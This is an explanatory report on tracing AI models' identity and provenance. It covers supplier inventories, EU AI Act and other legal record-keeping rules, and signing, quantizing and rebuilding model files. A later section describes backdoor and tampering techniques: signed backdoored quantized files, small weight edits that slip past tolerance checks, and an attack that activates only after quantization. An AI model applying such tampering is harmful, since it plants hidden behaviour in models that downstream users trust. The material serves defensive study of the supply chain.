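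Their own proposal is a shorter starting list of 21 fields for models and datasets. It distinguishes between a model's supplier, where a company got the files, and its origin, the organization that created the model. This would help with models like bartowski's quantized version of DeepSeek's model, where the distributor, the person who converted the files and the original developers are all different. Like the G7 list, the proposal has a field for the model's hash but none for the producer's signature.

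### Cost, secrecy, stale data and few readers

Friedman and Leiserson take several objections seriously, starting with cost. If every large customer designs its own form, a supplier has to enter much the same information many times, and each customer needs its own software and training to read the responses. Suppliers might also spend heavily on collecting details that do little to reduce risk. Shared fields and automatic tools would lower the cost, but the memo doesn't estimate how much an inventory costs now or how much standardization would save, which matters most to small producers.

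Secrecy is harder to overcome. Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the models that people use most. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps, in the hope that customers will push for more disclosure. But the hospital still couldn't use the inventory to check whether a poisoned dataset had gone into its model, which is the kind of problem inventories are meant to help people find.

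Inventories also go out of date. CISA wants a new one for every version but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that producing and reading them all could overwhelm providers and customers. For example, OpenAI's `chat-latest` moved to a newer model four times between May and October 2026, and each move would have called for a new inventory. CISA suggests that customers could fetch a current snapshot automatically.

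That would help with changes to the model but not with everything an AI system does. An AI agent may consult websites, call outside tools and start other agents that disappear when their task is done. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an inventory can list a system's components but can't capture its state or behaviour at a particular moment. Logs of an agent's actions would be more useful to an investigator who wants to know why it deleted a file.

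The last problem is that an inventory doesn't help if nobody reads it. The G7 group writes that an inventory isn't sufficient on its own and that organizations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. CISA makes a similar point about security advisories, which are notices that a component has a flaw or that a reported flaw doesn't affect it. A program can match these notices against an inventory only if both identify the component the same way. This is difficult for models. DistilBERT, for example, has gone by two names on the same site.

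There is little evidence on how customers use AI inventories. Friedman and Leiserson report that a 2024 government showcase of software inventories had sign-ups for more than 24 tools, and that one tracker listed 88 related standards and regulations by June 2026. They also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI inventories internally. This shows that companies sell inventory tools and that authorities want inventories, but not how often customers search them or whether inventories have helped customers find a dangerous model sooner. Friedman and Leiserson concede that market demand for AI inventories is still immature.

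A less demanding option is to require suppliers to keep an inventory without sharing it. The payment card industry already requires companies that handle card data to keep a list of the custom and third-party software components they use. Friedman and Leiserson offer a contract clause under which an AI supplier "shall" maintain such a list and use it to assess new risks quickly. Keeping the list private would protect trade secrets and spare customers from reading thousands of files. But the hospital would have to trust Birch that the list existed and was accurate, and its main remedy if Birch had lied would be a lawsuit.

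They therefore regard a private list as a first step and want governments to require shared inventories later. Their model law would give an official 540 days to settle the minimum contents with industry, researchers and civil society, and another 180 days to start changing the rules for government contracts, so almost two years would pass before those rules began to change. The delay is meant to let people agree on the contents first, because an earlier requirement would produce the incompatible forms that make inventories expensive.

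## What do laws require providers to record about a model's identity?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on this subject. It requires companies to keep records about certain models and systems, but it does not require anyone to sign a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their records on general-purpose models.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name. For a model, this is usually the producer. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the EU AI Act, shows that the rules also cover foreign companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Alibaba and DeepSeek must therefore comply if they offer such models there.

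A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, as a rough guide, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with eight billion parameters passes that threshold after about two trillion tokens. DistilBERT is far too small to qualify, but we will assume that Alder's model does.

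### From the Act's lists to the Code's form

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose models four duties:

- keep technical documentation that authorities can request
- give information to companies that build the model into their own AI systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Annexes to the Act list the minimum contents of the first two items. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces the list for authorities, which includes the release date, methods of distribution, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The European Commission's *Annex XII* has a similar list for companies that build on the model. Neither list includes the model's name, version or hash. Annex XII mentions "versions" only for other software used with the model. Alder would find it hard to document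 a model without naming it, but a name as vague as "Alder's language model" would satisfy both lists.

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 is more specific. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, sets out what companies that sign the Code promise to document. The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* has a field for each item, with crosses to mark its intended readers: the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission; national authorities; and "downstream providers", companies such as Birch that build AI systems on someone else's model.

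| Field | What the provider enters | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | A unique identifier, and the names of the public versions the document covers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model authenticity | Evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity, "where available" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Release dates | First release anywhere, and release on the EU market | Yes | Yes | Yes |
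| Model dependencies | Names and relevant versions of the general-purpose models it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types of data source | Web crawling, user data, synthetic data and so on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training process | Main stages, methods and design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of parameters | The total, to at least two significant figures | Yes | Range only | Range only |

The Form's example of a unique identifier is "Llama 3.1-405B". Meta released both a base model and an instruction-tuned model of that size, so this name doesn't identify a single set of weights. A commit hash would identify the exact weights, but the Form doesn't require one.

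Downstream providers should receive their part of the information without having to ask. Authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it, and national authorities have to go through that office. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and can ask only for items that are strictly necessary. The hospital, which uses Birch's product but doesn't develop AI systems, is not an intended reader.

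Companies that sign the Code also promise to update the documentation when the information in it changes, including for new versions of the model, and to keep old editions until ten years after the model reaches the market. An investigator in 2032 could compare what Alder wrote about versions 1.2 and 1.3. Smaller changes may go unrecorded, because the Form doesn't clearly require an entry for a fix like the one OpenAI made to GPT-6 Sol's image encoding.

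### A hash "where available"

As evidence of a model's authenticity, the Form suggests a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or the web address of the service if the model is hosted.

A provider that has the files can compute a hash in minutes, so it could hardly argue that no hash is available. But the Form doesn't specify a hash function or which files to hash, and it doesn't require a signature. A hash of the weights alone, without the chat template, would be acceptable. The web address is even weaker evidence, because the provider can change the model behind it.

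There is no clear reason to withhold the hash from downstream providers. Birch needs it to check that it has Alder's real files, and a hash reveals nothing about the weights. The hash may be withheld because the same field can hold more sensitive evidence, such as internal training records. Birch can ask Alder for extra information, and under the Code Alder normally has 14 days to reply. But Alder has to provide only what Birch needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, and Alder could argue that Birch needs the hash for neither purpose. Alder can still choose to publish the hash, and Oliver and Bommasani encourage companies to consider making their documentation public.

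Information about dependencies, by contrast, goes to all three groups. If Alder had made its model by fine-tuning one of Qwen's, Birch would learn that from the documentation. But Alder would have to list only the base model's name and version, not its hash, so Birch couldn't match the entry to a particular file. The field also covers only models already placed on the market, so Alder wouldn't have to list a base model that it had developed and never released.

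The Code also requires companies to protect the records from unintended alteration. Digitally signing the documentation would be an obvious way to do this, but the Code only encourages companies to follow established technical standards.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

Article 53 is binding, but signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Such a company starts from the Act's own annexes, which don't mention names, versions or hashes.

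Signing a code of practice doesn't guarantee compliance either. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", a package meant to simplify the rules. Its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they create no presumption that a company complies. A European harmonised standard would create that presumption for the duties it covers. If Europe's standards bodies required a hash or signature in such a standard, companies would have a much stronger reason to provide one.

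### The exemption for open models

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or for downstream providers. To qualify, a model needs a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that bans commercial use would probably not qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for general-purpose models.

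The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treat open models as already highly transparent. This is a good argument for some of the Form's fields, since anyone who downloads Qwen3-8B can count its parameters and read its configuration file. But they can't tell from a folder of weights who first published it or which model it came from, so the argument is poor for the fields on authenticity and dependencies.

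The exemption also removes most of the cases where the authenticity field would be useful. The Form suggests a hash for downloadable models, but many of those are open and therefore exempt. The field still applies to models with systemic risk and to downloadable models under more restrictive licences. For most other models, the Form suggests only a web address.

Open models also pass through the most hands. If Qwen and DeepSeek both meet the exemption's conditions, the Act doesn't require a Model Documentation Form or equivalent at any point in the chain that ends with LM Studio's quantized files.

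### The summary that everyone can read

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that the exemption does not free providers of open models from having to publish a training summary, as other providers do. The summary is mainly for copyright holders and other people whose data may have gone into a model, but it also identifies the model.

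The European Commission's summary template (2025) begins with the provider's name and contact details. It then has fields for "Versioned model name(s)" and "Model dependencies", where a company that modified an existing general-purpose model has to name that model. Elsewhere in the summary, providers name any general-purpose models on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data.

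A full summary for DeepSeek's fine-tuned model would list Qwen3 8B Base as the dependency and DeepSeek-R1-0528 as a source of synthetic data, on a public page that the hospital could read. The duty applies only if DeepSeek counts as the provider of a new model, which depends mainly on how much computing power the modification took. The same rule could have required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 when it released Composer 2, if Cursor counted as a provider under the Act.

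A modifier's summary covers only the data used for the modification. To learn what data the base model was trained on, a reader has to find the base model's summary by the model's name, because the template doesn't provide a hash to connect the two summaries.

The summary is also not detailed enough to identify an exact release. According to the European Commission's FAQ, several versions can share a summary if its contents would be identical for each. Providers that continue training a model have to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference, so a provider could release several sets of weights between updates. The summary doesn't show the exact mix of data either, since providers give the amount of each type, such as text or images, only as one of three very broad ranges.

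The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and demand changes. It doesn't check whether individual works went into a model, so a false entry about dependencies could go uncorrected until an outsider noticed it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as time for providers to work with the AI Office. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

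Many older models therefore have no paperwork yet. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of it came out in spring 2025, so neither company needs to publish a summary until August 2027. Alibaba gets no such delay for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, if it offers the model in the EU.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A start-up with €2 million in turnover could in theory be fined €15 million.

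The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained these powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and says the office now expects companies to have their documentation drafted. The office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which Birch could use if Alder never sent it the information in Annex XII.

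### Version history in high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and those used as safety components of some regulated products. These rules apply to the whole system, which may contain several models.

Suppose Birch uses its fine-tuned model in a product that ranks emergency patients by urgency, a use that the Act lists as high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what Birch's technical documentation has to contain, and it covers identity better than the lists for general-purpose models do. Birch has to record:

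- its own name, the system's version and how that version relates to earlier ones
- the versions of relevant software or firmware
- any pre-trained systems from other companies, and how Birch used or modified them
- the provenance of the training data, where relevant
- relevant changes to the system throughout its life

Annex IV requires the people responsible for tests to date and sign the test reports, though nothing suggests that the signatures must be digital. The annex doesn't mention hashes, but Birch could tie each report to exact files by entering the hash of its manifest in both the report and the version history.

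The requirement to describe outside models also allows vague answers. An authority would learn much less from "An open language model, which we fine-tuned" than from "Alder 1.2, weights 9c41…". The Digital Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form, which the Commission still has to create. The form's design will affect how much detail companies like Birch give.

Birch can get the missing details from Alder by contract. Under Article 25 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Birch could ask for Alder's hashes, signing identity and notice of new versions. In the Omnibus, the European Union added fines for breaking this rule.

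The rule on written agreements exempts suppliers that offer components to the public under an open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. So Alibaba may not have to prepare documentation for companies that build on an open Qwen model, but it would need a written agreement with any company that puts the model in a high-risk system. Companies download such models without contacting the producer, and the article doesn't specify whether accepting a licence counts as a written agreement.

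### Event logs

High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. The logs are meant to help people spot risks, notice substantial changes to a system and monitor how it works in practice. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

The Act doesn't require each log entry to name the model or its version. If Birch's product gave a patient the wrong priority at 1:50 a.m. on March 3, an investigator would have to compare that time with Birch's record of updates to work out which model was running. This would work if Birch replaced the model everywhere at once and recorded the time, but not if it updated hospitals one by one over a week and recorded only the start date. Adding the manifest's hash to every log entry would identify the model with almost no extra effort.

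The logs may also be deleted long before the other records. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system reaches the market, but an investigator who learns of a problem after seven months may find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the log.

### The public database

The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) requires providers to use an EU database to register most of the high-risk systems on the EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses before placing them on the market. Providers also have to register a system in one of the listed areas if they have concluded that it is not high-risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the public part of the database should be free, searchable and machine-readable.

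The entry includes the system's trade name and any other unambiguous reference that allows the system to be identified and traced. The provider chooses the reference, which could be a version number or a hash. The entry doesn't have to name the model inside the system, so a search for "Alder" wouldn't find Birch's product.

Public authorities that use a high-risk system must also register. The original version of the Act (European Union, 2024) requires their entries to include the web address of the provider's entry, so a public hospital's entry would link to Birch's. This resembles the chain of records that SLSA builds with hashes, except that Birch can edit the linked entry.

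The Omnibus shortened the entries for systems that a provider considers not to be high-risk. Providers no longer have to list the EU countries where they offer such a system or summarize why they consider it not high-risk, but they must still document their assessment and show it to national authorities on request.

### Which EU duties apply now

The EU had planned to apply the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus postponed most of them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

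| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Documentation and training summaries for new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| August 2, 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models from before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as Birch's |
| August 2, 2028 | Technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety laws |
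| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

It is unclear whether Birch must register its system before December 2027. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but registration is in the fifth, so the duty formally began on August 2, 2026. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the first section, and they don't apply to Birch's kind of system until December 2027. Birch could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to register before then.

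Systems already on the market when the rules begin don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly. If Birch starts selling its product in November 2027, the Act won't require a version history until Birch makes a significant change to the design. If the product is intended for public hospitals that count as public authorities, the requirement will apply from August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives companies a reason to describe changes as minor, and without earlier records a regulator would struggle to show otherwise.

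### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of hardware and software products, requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials, an inventory that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies in a common machine-readable format. They also have to put a type, batch or serial number, or some other identifier, on the product. In addition, they must protect programs and configuration from unauthorized changes and distribute security updates securely. Signatures are a standard way to meet these last two requirements, though the law doesn't require a particular method.

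These duties apply from December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. An inventory makes these reports easier to prepare, but it isn't required yet.

The law defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers, so a manufacturer might list the program that runs Alder's model in the inventory but leave out the model. Market surveillance authorities can demand the inventory, but the manufacturer decides whether customers see it. The law excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so it might not cover Birch's product. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could include many of the models on Hugging Face.

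Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Securing updates under the Cyber Resilience Act will therefore help some companies comply with the AI Act.

### California and New York

US states and China have no equivalent of the Model Documentation Form. They require names, dates or filing numbers in particular situations.

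| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires about identity |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, on the largest models | In force since January 1, 2026 | A public report for each new or substantially modified model, with its release date |
| California AB 2013, on training data | In force since January 1, 2026 | A public description of the training datasets |
| California SB 942, on AI-generated media | Start date of August 2, 2026, after a one-time delay | A hidden label with the system's name and version number |
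| New York's RAISE Act, on the largest models | Enacted, with a start date of January 1, 2027 | Public disclosures similar to those under SB 53 |
| US federal purchasing memo M-26-04 | Binds federal agencies, not developers | A model card, system card or data card from the supplier |
| China's measures on generative AI services | In force since August 15, 2023 | A filing with regulators for many public services |
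| China's labelling measures | In force since September 1, 2025 | A hidden label with the provider's name or code |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's rough threshold for general-purpose models. Its required report must include the release date, the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It doesn't have to include a version number, a hash or the base model. The developer will naturally name the model, but can choose as broad a name as it likes.

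AB 2013 applies to much smaller systems. It requires developers to write a new description of the data when they substantially modify a generative AI system, including by fine-tuning. If Birch offered its model to the public in California, it would have to describe the clinic letters in general terms. The law requires information about datasets, so Birch could comply without mentioning Alder.

California's clearest rule about versions is in SB 942, which covers providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. Where feasible, each image, video or audio clip these systems produce must carry a hidden label with the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The rule doesn't cover text. An investigator could use the label to trace a fake photograph to "version 4.2" of an image generator, but would still need the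 provider to say which weights that version used.

The EU's rule on marking AI-generated content is less specific. Providers must make such content detectable as artificial, but they don't have to name the system that generated it. The deadline for systems from before August 2026 passed on December 2. California also goes further by regulating hosting sites as well as producers. From January 1, 2027, websites that offer generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer any that leave out the hidden labels. This requirement doesn't show whether a downloaded model is authentic.

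New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The governor and legislature agreed on changes that made it similar to SB 53, so developers will probably be able to use much the same report in both states.

### US federal policy and China

Congress has passed no general law requiring developers to name models, number their versions or publish hashes. Bills on AI models remain proposals. CISA and NIST recommend inventories, but private companies are not required to keep them.

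The federal government has more influence as a customer. In December 2025 the White House's budget office issued M-26-04, which tells agencies what to obtain when they buy large language models. The list includes a model, system or data card, which normally names and describes the model. A supplier could meet this request without giving a hash or a signature. In January 2026 the same office withdrew a government-wide requirement that software suppliers confirm they follow secure development practices. Agencies can still ask for a software inventory, but each now decides for itself.

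China comes closer to a public register of models. Companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes lists of the services it has accepted. In April 2024 the regulator told companies to display the name and filing number of the model they use, prominently in the application or on its details page. A user of a Chinese chatbot built on Qwen could therefore look up the number in an official list and see which company filed the model, which few users of Western applications can do.

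A filing number identifies a service that the regulator has accepted, not a set of files, so users can't use it to find out which weights answered their question or to check a download. The measures apply to services for the public in China, so a developer that only posts weights for download may have nothing to file. China's hidden labels on AI-generated content contain the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Unlike California's, they don't have to include the system's version.

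## What do the original's signature and records say about a modified copy?

Laws and standards mostly require records of a model as its provider released it, but many people run a modified copy. Bartowski's quantized version of DeepSeek's model contains none of the weight files that DeepSeek published. If DeepSeek had signed those files, bartowski's version would fail the signature check, just as an attacker's altered copy would. The failure would show that the bytes differ, but not whether someone had compressed the model carefully or planted a backdoor in it.

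### What each kind of change does to the files

Quantization programs divide the weights into small groups and choose a scale for each group. For example, with a scale of 0.06, a program stores the neighbouring weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.22 as the whole numbers 5, −2, 1 and 4. The software that runs the model multiplies these by the scale to get 0.30, −0.12, 0.06 and 0.24. The whole numbers take up much less memory than the original weights, but the new file matches none of the hashes in the original's signed manifest.

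Fine-tuning changes some or all of the weights, and each changed weight file gets a new hash. The tokenizer and any other files the modifier leaves alone keep their old hashes. An OMS check of the whole folder would fail, but the hospital could still confirm that Birch's tokenizer is the one Alder signed.

A LoRA adapter does not change the base model's weights. For each weight matrix W₀ that it adapts, training produces two thin matrices, A and B. The software computes with W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, where r is the adapter's rank and α is a fixed number that controls its strength. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter adds 65,536 numbers for it. The hospital can check Alder's signature on the base model and Birch's on the adapter. If Birch merges the adapter into the base weights and publishes the result, Alder's signature no longer matches.

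Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. If a weight is 0.30 in one parent and 0.10 in the other, it becomes 0.20 in the merged model, whose file matches neither parent's. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) criticizes in-toto and SLSA for assuming that each artifact has a single parent and that repeating a step always gives the same result. The first criticism is slightly overstated, because a SLSA record can list several inputs, as Birch's did. But the producer of a merged model would have to invent its own way to state how much each parent contributed.

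Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the output of another model, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. DeepSeek's small model has both a base model and a teacher, since its weights started as Qwen3 8B Base and its training text came from DeepSeek-R1-0528. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared models' weights and rated distilled models as unrelated to their teachers, so the record kept by the student's producer may be the only evidence of the link. If the teacher is an online service, the producer has no file to hash and can record only a name.

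| Change | The original's weights | What the original's signature still covers | What a record of the change should list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Rewritten with fewer bits | Usually nothing, because common formats pack everything into a new file | Source weights, settings, calibration file, software build |
| Fine-tuning | Partly or wholly adjusted | Files that the modifier left alone | Base model, data, code, settings |
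| LoRA adapter | Unchanged | The whole base model | Base model and fine-tuning data |
| Merging | Blended with other models' weights | Files copied from that parent | Every parent and its share |
| Distillation | Absent from the student | Nothing in the student | The teacher and the text it generated |

### A new signature on a modified model

The Coalition for Secure AI wants anyone who modifies a model to sign the result. Suppose a volunteer, Cedar, quantizes Alder's model and signs the new file. The hospital can check that the file came from Cedar and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature doesn't show whether Cedar started from Alder's model, or what else Cedar did to it.

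Liu and Tsai's *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) points out that a dishonest quantizer can sign a file containing a backdoor just as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. Alder's signature doesn't show whether the quantized copy is faithful, because it covers a different file.

Some producers quantize their own models, so users have to trust only the producer. IBM, for example, converts and quantizes its Granite models with an automated process in its *gguf* repository. A signature on the quantized file still wouldn't prove that this process made it from the original model.

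### How many popular models can outsiders rebuild?

Re-derivation is a stronger check, in which an outsider repeats the quantization from its stated inputs and sees whether the result is the same file. Some ordinary software is already checked this way. Liu and Tsai cite tests in which more than 96% of the packages in a version of Debian, a Linux operating system, produced the same bytes when rebuilt.

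In August 2026 they listed the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Two repositories contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For each, Liu and Tsai picked one file, read its header and looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights that the publisher quantized
- the version of the quantization program
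- the calibration file, if the publisher used one
- details of the software build, such as the compiler, the processor type or the rounding settings

None of the 198 repositories recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the quantization under the study's protocol, although an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration file for 148 of them. That count is lenient because the weights can come from whatever model the publisher names as the base. For a fine-tuned model, this may be the parent rather than the version the publisher quantized. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must contain a full-precision file.

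The zero reflects how little publishers write down and doesn't show that the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no field for the software build, so no file could have passed on its header alone. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards too. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler, processor type or rounding setting used for the quantization. A checker could still try likely builds until one gave a matching hash, and Liu and Tsai's tests show that this would work for at least three of the 198 files.

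### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the 4-bit and 8-bit versions, eight files in total, from four repositories by bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. Each repository also contains a full-precision model and a calibration file.

They reproduced one of the eight by following the model cards alone. They then added two details that the cards omit, a compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make, and five on arm64 processors, which recent Apple computers use.

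The table shows how many tensors matched. Tensors are the separate blocks of numbers that make up a model's weights.

| Model and format | Model card alone, x86 | With both details, x86 | With both details, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 | 141 of 339 |
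| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |

Liu and Tsai compared tensors rather than whole files because the quantization program writes the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer into the header. An OMS manifest hashes whole files, so someone rebuilding the file with a different folder name would get a different hash even if every weight were identical, unless everyone agreed to leave the path out.

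The four repositories all came from one publisher, so their results may not apply to the other 194. Liu and Tsai got the same result with an IBM Granite model, but bartowski had quantized that one too.

### Rounding, recipes and calibration

The compiler setting matters because a processor can compute a × b + c in two ways. It can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both operations in one fused instruction and round once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A fused instruction subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded 5.6088 and gets 0.0088. The compiler, which turns source code into a program, determines which method the program uses. In recent llama.cpp releases, the default build fuses these operations on arm64 but not on x86.

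Such small differences affect the output because the quantization program tries many scales for each group of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. For the four weights in the earlier example, a scale of 0.06 gives a clearly smaller error than 0.05. But when two scales give nearly equal errors, a rounding difference can change which one the program keeps, and the whole group is then stored differently.

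With fusion turned off, the two processor types gave matching results for all four formats that Liu and Tsai compared, up from only one with the default builds. Turning it off changed a standard measure of the model's quality by 0.06%, which is within the margin of error. Another developer has proposed turning fusion off by default in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

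The second missing detail is the recipe, or the precision of each tensor. The 4-bit files are labeled "Q4_K_M", but bartowski kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others at five, six or eight bits. In the Qwen3.5 models, 75 to 100 tensors differed from llama.cpp's standard settings for that label. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce all 23 formats that bartowski published for the smallest model. On x86, they couldn't reproduce any of them from the labels alone, but they reproduced all 23 once they had the recipes. Publishers need to do little to fix this, because a checker can read the recipe from the finished file's header.

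The calibration file is harder to recreate. A publisher makes it by running the model on sample text and recording which weights matter most, so that quantization can preserve those most accurately. Liu and Tsai repeated this with the same text and the same llama.cpp release. None of the 186 entries in their file exactly matched the published ones, although the typical difference was only about one part in 18,000. When they quantized the model with their own file, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. The publisher therefore has to supply the exact file, and a signed record should include its hash.

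The one file they couldn't reproduce on either processor type came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its code to the chip it is built on. They tried six builds, and the closest one matched half of the tensors. The two extra failures on arm64 were each caused by a single tensor with blocks of zeros, which the two processor types store as different bytes with the same numerical value.

Before quantizing a model, publishers convert the producer's files to full-precision GGUF, and this step was easier to check. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the only model they tested it on, and got exactly the file that bartowski had published. If Qwen signed its releases, a checker could link such a file to Qwen's signature by repeating the conversion.

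### Why a near match is not enough

If honest rebuilds differ slightly, a checker might accept any file that is close enough. Liu and Tsai tested this approach on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Honest differences between two builds affected 0.22% of the weights and were usually tiny, while crude tampering changed each altered weight by about twenty times as much. A rule based on the size of the changes reliably caught random tampering that affected at least 0.2% of the weights. Below that level, an attacker could hide about two million edits.

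A more careful attack needed far fewer edits. Slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Every edit was small enough to pass the rule, but a single one would have caused a mismatch in an exact comparison of hashes.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks and a checker rebuilds k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is roughly 1 − e^(−km/N) when k is much smaller than N. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, the checker has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of detection. If only one is altered, the same chance requires rebuilding 95% of the file, and it is simpler to rebuild all of it.

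### A signed record that others can test

Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a list of everything that went into the file: hashes of the source weights and calibration file, the full recipe, software build details, and the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata. They call this list a manifest, though it is closer to a provenance record than to the list of files in OMS.

Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed results in a transparency log. The hospital could look up Cedar's file there without rebuilding anything. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a file that doesn't match its record, if the record is complete enough for honest rebuilders to get the same result.

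According to Liu and Tsai, none of the current specifications they examined requires all this information. An OMS signature may cover a calibration file that happens to be in the folder, but it doesn't tie that file to the quantized model. SLSA has general fields that could hold the missing details, but producers can leave them out. The August 2026 revision of Sharif's draft on model lifecycles records hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. A checker can use the tool's hash to recognize the same program, but not to work out how to build an equivalent one on another machine.

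Exact re-derivation also can't show that the source model was harmless. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack on GGUF in which the full-precision model contains malicious behaviour that appears only after quantization. If Alder's model had been built this way, Cedar could quantize it honestly, every rebuilder could confirm the result, and the hospital would still receive a dangerous model.

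The calibration file is another weak point, because the quantizer chooses it. The record shows which file Cedar used, but not whether Cedar chose it to steer the result. The tests also covered only quantization by llama.cpp on CPUs. Liu and Tsai suggest that GPU methods may need hardware attestation instead.

### How to chain signatures

A signed record for one step becomes more useful when it connects to a signed record for the step before. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this signature chaining and makes it the second of its three maturity levels. Anyone who modifies a model does the following:

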